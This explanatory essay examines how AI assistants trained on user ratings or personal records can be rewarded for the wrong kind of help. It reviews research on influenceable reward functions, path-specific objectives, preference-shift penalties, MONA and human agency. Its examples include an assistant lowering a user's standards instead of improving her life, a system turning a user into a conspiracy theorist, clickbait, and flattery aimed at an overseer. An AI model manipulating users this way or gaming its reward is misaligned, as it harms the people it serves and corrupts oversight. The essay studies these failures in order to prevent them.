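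Suppose Maya's assistant is rewarded for her recorded pay. It can press her to take extra paid shifts or help her find a job with reasonable hours. Both mostly take her time and energy, and c is 1 for both tasks.

| Task | Effect on recorded pay (m) | Effect on her life (v) | Effort that maximises the reward | Effort that serves her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra paid shifts | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
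| A job with reasonable hours | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Either way, the burden of the effort on her is ½(4² + 1²) = 8.5. If the assistant maximises its reward, her life improves by 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8, which is less than that burden. If it did what was best for her, her life would improve by 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17.

This kind of distortion is harder to object to because it often does some good. After Chicago's public school system began holding schools accountable for their results in 1996–97, maths and reading scores rose sharply. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, held more back a year, and shifted effort away from science and social studies, which counted less towards the results.

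Campbell's law describes only a tendency, and some crude measures work better than their critics expect. Officials dropped a cost target for the training agencies because they worried it led the agencies to offer quick job placement instead of proper training. The agencies then offered more vocational classes, which were long and expensive. Trainees' earnings gains fell because these classes raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report some evidence that paying contractors by results raises measured performance, but often with distortions. They also report that some governments have gone back to fixed payments.

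### Whose list is it?

Even an indicator that no one could fake would reflect someone's view of what a good life contains. Objective list theories of wellbeing have the same problem, but a developer's list would shape millions of private conversations. The ranking of US states partly avoided this problem because its weights came from what people gave up to live somewhere. But house prices reflect the tastes of people who can afford to move, and relationships, such as being on good terms with one's sister, have no market price.

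Some people reasonably want things the list leaves out. A man who gives up his salary for a year to nurse his dying mother will earn less, owe more, sleep badly and see fewer friends. Four of the six indicators would get worse, yet he may never regret his choice. An assistant rewarded for improving those indicators would have an incentive to talk him out of it.

A developer could let each person choose the indicators before the first conversation. Maya would probably choose her debt, and the man might choose none. This would answer much of the objection, but people's priorities change. Also, someone whose main aim is to be a better father would find no indicator for it.

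Using these records as a reward would also require surveillance, because a company would need them for every user whose conversations it trained on. It would hold people's payslips, loan balances, clinic visits and movements alongside whatever they had confided in the assistant. Many users would refuse, perhaps starting with those who have heavy debts or an illness they want to hide. The assistant would then learn from the users with the least trouble.

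### Using records to check ratings

The records are more useful for checking an assistant trained in some other way. Oswald and Wu quote French president Nicolas Sarkozy's commission on measuring social progress, which concluded that both objective and subjective measures give important information about quality of life. Comparing the two can reveal problems that neither shows alone.

| Users' ratings | Their records | Likely explanations |
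|---|---|---|
| Higher | Better | The assistant helped, or these users were recovering anyway |
| Higher | No better | The assistant soothed them or lowered their standards, or their lives improved in a way the records miss, such as a safer street |
| No higher | Better | The assistant pushed them into jobs they dislike, or it helped them and they now expect more |
| Lower | Worse | The assistant did harm, or these users had bad luck |

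A comparison group would help with the first and last rows, but for the middle rows an auditor would have to interview users. If Moving to Opportunity had been an assistant, its results would have fallen into the second row, and an auditor who relied on the table alone might have accused it of making people feel content without improving their lives.

Asking people factual questions can fill some of the gaps in records. For example, payroll records don't include Maya's unpaid hours, but she can report them herself. She might misremember them, or stop counting the time she spends answering emails in bed.

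An audit also needs data from far fewer people than a reward does. Suppose 10% of people using the current version of an assistant change jobs within a year, compared with 12% of those using a new one. A study would need just under 4,000 volunteers on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A service with hundreds of millions of users would need to ask only a small fraction of them for their records.

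Employers already combine measures in this way. Heckman and colleagues describe a study of car dealerships that judged managers on several measures that offset each other's faults, gave less weight to those that encouraged short-term thinking, and added bonuses based on a superior's judgement. But adding more measures doesn't always work. When Britain's job centres paid teams for meeting five targets, the teams placed more people in work, but performance on the quality targets, which were measured less precisely, barely changed. If an assistant's reward combined Maya's pay with her rating, training would favour whichever was easier to raise.

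Keeping the records out of training only partly avoids this. If the company releases whichever version does best in the audit, its choices will gradually favour assistants that do well on those particular records. Heckman and colleagues advise designers of such schemes to expect to review and revise their rules regularly. A developer could do this by checking debts one year and qualifications the next, but it would then be harder to tell whether the assistant was getting better.

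## Can the training objective be written so that changing the person earns nothing?

Training on records of Maya's pay and debts can reward the wrong kind of help, and collecting those records is intrusive. A developer might prefer to keep her ratings and change how training uses them. If training kept applying the standards she had at the start, the assistant would gain nothing by lowering them. Hibbard suggested something similar, and several technical proposals develop the idea. This approach works well for Maya, but it gives no credit for Tom's recovery from depression, because that also changed how he judged a life that had stayed much the same.

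### A model of a person who can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with a case much like Maya's. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have found this horrifying.

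Reinforcement learning usually describes a task with a set of situations, a set of actions and one fixed rule for scoring what happens. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a family of rules, one for each state of mind the person could be in. Their model has five parts:

- **S**, the situations that can arise, such as Maya's job and debt.
- **Θ**, the person's possible *cognitive states*. Each state θ covers whatever in the person's mind affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
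- **A**, the actions the system can take.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that action a turns situation s and cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′.
- **R_θ(s, a, s′)**, the value that a person in state θ gives to that step.

T includes θ′, so an action can change the person as well as the situation. Each R_θ covers every possible step, so a person in one state of mind can evaluate what would happen to them in another.

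Bob, one of the paper's examples, shows why this matters. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system's reward is the sum of Bob's evaluations at the time he makes them. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H, while showing him theories at every step earns

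−100 + 100(H − 1).

Over two steps, the total reward is 20 for leaving Bob alone and 0 for showing him theories. Over three steps, it is 30 for leaving him alone and 100 for showing him theories, so the system now does best by turning him into someone he would have hated to become.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a system's behaviour, written π, with a baseline that always does nothing. The system influences the person if

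P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | do nothing),

meaning that the person's mind is likely to develop differently with the system than without it. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every behaviour that maximises it influences the person in this sense.

This test is broader than Everitt and Hutter's method of following arrows from a decision to the reward, because it also counts side effects. If going to interviews taught Maya to expect more from employers, job help would count as influence even if the reward didn't depend on her expectations. The test detects change but doesn't show whether the change is welcome. It also needs a definition of doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues concede is hard to give in practice. A company could compare an assistant's users with similar people who don't have it.

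### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Once a person's evaluations can change, a developer has to decide which of them to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

| Objective | Whose evaluation scores each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at that step | Rewards converting Bob if training looks three or more steps ahead |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step, because only the converted Bob's view counts |
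| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to develop better than they would have alone |
| Constrained | The person at that step, but the system must leave the development of their mind unchanged | Often allows only doing nothing |
| One-step | The person at that step, with no later steps counted | Rewards clickbait |
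| Privileged | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Improvement by every reachable set of standards | Every state of mind the person could reach, and none may find the result worse than doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow the real-time objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can resemble the final objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, so a reply that changes their opinion by flattering or misleading them benefits from that change. Training on a fixed model of a person's preferences resembles the initial objective. In one example, a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have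 come to question them himself.

The initial objective doesn't guarantee that people stay as they were. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant that follows his initial ambition will push him into poetry, where he becomes unhappy and no longer wants to write. The objective gives the assistant no reason to make him unhappy or to avoid doing so.

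The real-time objective can even favour an action that the person rejects in every state of mind. Suppose someone values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they value being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. In both states, they prefer being left alone by a margin of 5 points. Yet influencing them at every step but the last earns the most over a long period, because it moves them into the state where both values are higher.

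The last objective in the table lets an assistant influence a person only in ways that all of the person's possible selves prefer to doing nothing. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would rather be a cook and the future teacher would rather be a teacher, but both think either career is better than staying stuck, so an assistant may encourage one of the careers. When a person's possible selves disagree more deeply, as Bob's do, the objective allows only doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

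### Maya and Tom by the same rules

The table below scores Maya's and Tom's lives in three ways. The first column of numbers uses the outlook each had at the start. The second uses the outlook each would have after the change, which for Maya means the lower standards and for Tom means judging as he does when he is well. The third uses the outlook each actually ends up with, as the final objective does. As before, the lower standards add 1.2 points to any life Maya might have.

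| What happens | Initial outlook | Changed outlook | Outlook at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya gets no help | 4 | 5.2 | 4 |
| The assistant lowers Maya's standards | 4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| The assistant helps Maya look for a job | 4.9 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Tom gets no treatment | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Tom gets treatment | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Soothing Maya beats job help by 5.2 to 4.9 when the developer scores each option by the standards she ends up with under that option. If the developer uses her initial standards for both, job help wins by 4.9 to 4. Job help also wins if both are scored by the lower standards she has after being soothed. Soothing comes out ahead only when the soothed Maya is judged by lower standards than the Maya who got job help.

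That seems a strong argument for fixing the standards in advance, but under fixed standards Tom's treatment earns nothing. His job, marriage and friends are the same with or without it, so his life rates 3 either way by his initial outlook and 7 either way by his outlook when well. Only the final objective rewards the treatment, and it also rewards soothing Maya.

The two cases have the same formal structure. In each, the action shifts the person to an outlook that produces a higher rating, without changing their circumstances. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and would want them again. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat nudging Diana and converting Bob alike, although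 many people would welcome the first and object to the second.

One could reply that Maya's first rating depended on her circumstances while Tom's hardly did, and that the model leaves this difference out. A richer model that included other possible lives would show the difference, and a developer could decide to distrust an outlook that rates every life the same. But a Stoic who has learned to be content anywhere might also rate every life the same, so the developer would still be judging which outlooks to trust. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could in principle settle such cases, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information from people.

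A developer also has to decide what counts as part of a person's situation and what counts as part of their mind. If Tom's depression counted as part of his situation, Tom would, once recovered, rate the untreated months well below 7, and treatment would be an improvement by his outlook when well. But, as before, a company could also count Maya's worrying as part of her situation.

Tom's own wishes offer a solution. Even at his lowest, he may want to get better, although he rates his life 3 whatever happens. In the model, people can't directly evaluate a change from one state of mind to another, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this. An assistant could then earn credit for helping Tom get the treatment he asked for, but none for changing Maya in a way she didn't ask for. This depends on what people ask for at the start, and some depressed people may not want treatment.

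### How far ahead should training look?

Another option is to keep the objective and change the horizon. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon can make more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It can also give influence more time to make up for an initial loss, as in Bob's case. But it can reveal harm that would not show up over a shorter horizon.

They prove a result about the second effect. Suppose a person can be in one of two states of mind, an action moves them permanently from the first to the second, and nothing happens by chance. If the best long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, the real-time objective favours the change whenever the horizon is long enough, because the reward lost in reaching the new state is fixed while the advantage of being in it grows with every step.

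For Maya, a longer horizon helps in one way and hurts in another. Suppose she keeps looking for a job and has a new 30% chance of finding one each month. Her average rating is 4.9 in the first month and

0.51 × 7 + 0.49 × 4 = 5.53

in the second, which makes 10.43 over two months. Lower standards alone give 5.2 + 5.2 = 10.4. Job help is therefore just ahead after two months, and its lead grows after that. But an assistant can do both. If it also lowers her standards without slowing her search, she will rate her life 8.2 instead of 7 once she has the new job, and will go on doing so every month. A long horizon would reward the assistant for finding her a job and also for lowering her standards.

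A system that counts only the present step will keep using clickbait, because a misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon could let a system discover how to make people addicted. Even with a long horizon, a system trained on a fixed number of steps does best by serving clickbait at the last step, since no later loss counts. Similarly, an assistant scored on Maya's rating at the end of the month would gain the most from a soothing conversation just before the survey.

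A system's horizon can also be longer than it looks. Video sites have trained systems to choose one recommendation at a time, based on how long the user would probably stay over the whole session. If a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system will behave as though it had planned the whole session. Likewise, an assistant trained one reply at a time on a monthly rating would have a horizon of about a month.

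### Scoring only one of the two paths

The earlier diagram of Maya's case had two paths from the assistant's reply to its reward, one through her life conditions and one through her mood and standards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training a system only on the first kind of path. The paper calls the protected part of the world *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm deliberately. People's political beliefs might be an example.

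Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. In the earlier notation, Maya's rating was f(C, M, S). The path-specific score is

f(C, M̄, S̄),

where M̄ and S̄ are the mood and standards she would have had by default. Soothing changes neither, so it earns nothing. Job help earns credit through her life conditions, C, but no credit for any boost that a better job gives her mood.

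Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a small puzzle in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, because the ice cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way and earns 1. When this agent acted at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. Similarly, an assistant that had accidentally lowered Maya's standards would be free to give her advice that suited the lower standards.

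The method requires three kinds of knowledge. First, someone has to decide what counts as delicate, and if all of a person's feelings count, Tom's treatment again earns no reward. Second, the developer has to estimate how the delicate part would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default system, using a rule for how people usually change, or freezing the starting values. Third, the developer has to know how Maya would have rated her new life by her old standards. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't show this, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

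Removing the incentive also doesn't stop the change. In a second experiment, a simulated recommender chose among ten types of article for ten types of user, and users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific training slowed this drift but did not stop it, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some. The training took less than 15% longer and did not meaningfully reduce how well the system predicted clicks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the protected state to be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. Nobody has shown that Maya's standards are stable. Months of sympathetic conversation might lower them even if the assistant isn't rewarded for it.

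### Penalties for shifting people's preferences

A developer can also penalize shifts in users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model, trained on past choices, that predicts before launch how a new recommender would change users' preferences. The paper treats it as safe for preferences to stay where they started, or to shift as they would if the recommender showed random items, which it calls a *natural* shift.

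The penalised recommender's reward gave equal weight to whether users liked an item at the time, whether they would have liked it with their initial preferences, and whether they would have liked it after a natural shift in preferences. The researchers tested it on simulated users who tend to adopt whatever preferences are convenient. In the table, a long horizon means that training counted rewards over the whole interaction.

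| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| One step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed most users towards the same preferences and showed them things they would originally have disliked. The penalty largely prevented this, but it lowered the value of the recommendations, measured by users' current preferences, from 7.49 to 5.28. That drop of about 30% would matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

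The penalised system predictably had the highest total, since its training rewarded those three quantities. The method also worked when the researchers trained the recommender only on predicted users, which is more informative. Its total was then 15.52, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. However, the predictions overestimated the unpenalised version's total, putting it at 7.17. A company that relied on them would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm.

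Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real people's preferences are more complicated. Their method also assumes that we know how people's preferences lead to their choices. A conversation has no obvious equivalent of a random recommender, because random replies would not show how Maya would have developed without an assistant.

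Averaging the three scores gives sensible answers for both Maya and Tom, assuming neither would have changed without help. Soothing Maya averages (5.2 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 4.4, less than the 4.9 for job help. Treating Tom averages (7 + 3 + 3) / 3 ≈ 4.3, more than the 3 for leaving him depressed. But the average treats a good change like Tom's the same as a bad one, counting a third of any rise that comes from a changed outlook. That is enough for Tom because he has no better option than treatment. If an assistant could soothe Maya by more than 2.7 points, a third of that would exceed the 0.9 that job help adds, and training would favour soothing again.

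### One step at a time, with an overseer's approval

One-step training gives a system no reason to carry out a slow plan to change someone, but it also gives it no reason to start a job search that will take weeks. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", adds foresight from outside the system. Each action earns

r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximises this sum for the present step alone. If Maya's assistant suggests applying for a job, her mood may drop that evening, but an overseer who thinks the application worthwhile can give it a high rᴬ.

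An assistant trained this way gets no extra reward if a strategy succeeds later in a way the overseer didn't foresee, so it has no incentive to learn obscure multi-step plans. Reward hacking can still happen within a single step, but *MONA* treats that as easier to deal with. For an assistant, single-step reward hacking includes flattery, so the method is only as good as the overseer's resistance to flattery. If Maya were the overseer, the assistant could still earn reward by telling her what she wanted to hear.

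An independent overseer who saw only the latest reply could approve one consoling message after another, just as a filter might. The overseer would need to see the earlier conversations and the goal Maya stated at the start, and to judge whether a job search was likely to succeed.

### Protecting people's control over their lives

A developer could try to protect a person's ability to set and pursue their own standards, rather than protecting particular ones. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it isn't enough for AI systems to do what people intend, because the systems can change those intentions. They define the loss of *agency* as losing control over one's present and future goals. They want training to measure this loss separately from the system's usefulness and penalise it directly, even at some economic cost.

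Mitelut and colleagues also warn that people can feel in control when they aren't, so a developer can't measure Maya's agency by asking whether she feels free. In their simulations, repeated recommendations reduced people's agency even though the systems were truthful and didn't coerce anyone. People's values could also change drastically even when the system's influence on them was 10 to 100 times weaker than their other influences. This matters for Maya, who is also influenced by her friends, family and colleagues. As a possible remedy, the researchers suggest a fixed limit on how far a system may influence anyone's values.

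These are simple simulations, and the paper is mainly concerned with future systems more intelligent than people. It also argues that AI systems will increasingly have to judge their effects on agency themselves, because people won't be able to predict those effects. In a commercial assistant, the company's software would then be responsible for reporting whether the company's product was harming users.

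Deciding what a penalty should count is also hard. If it counted the options Maya no longer considers, it would discourage the assistant from talking her out of changing jobs. But people also give up options on purpose, for instance when they marry or settle in a town, and the penalty would treat those decisions as losses unless the developer could tell them apart from decisions the assistant had led people to make.
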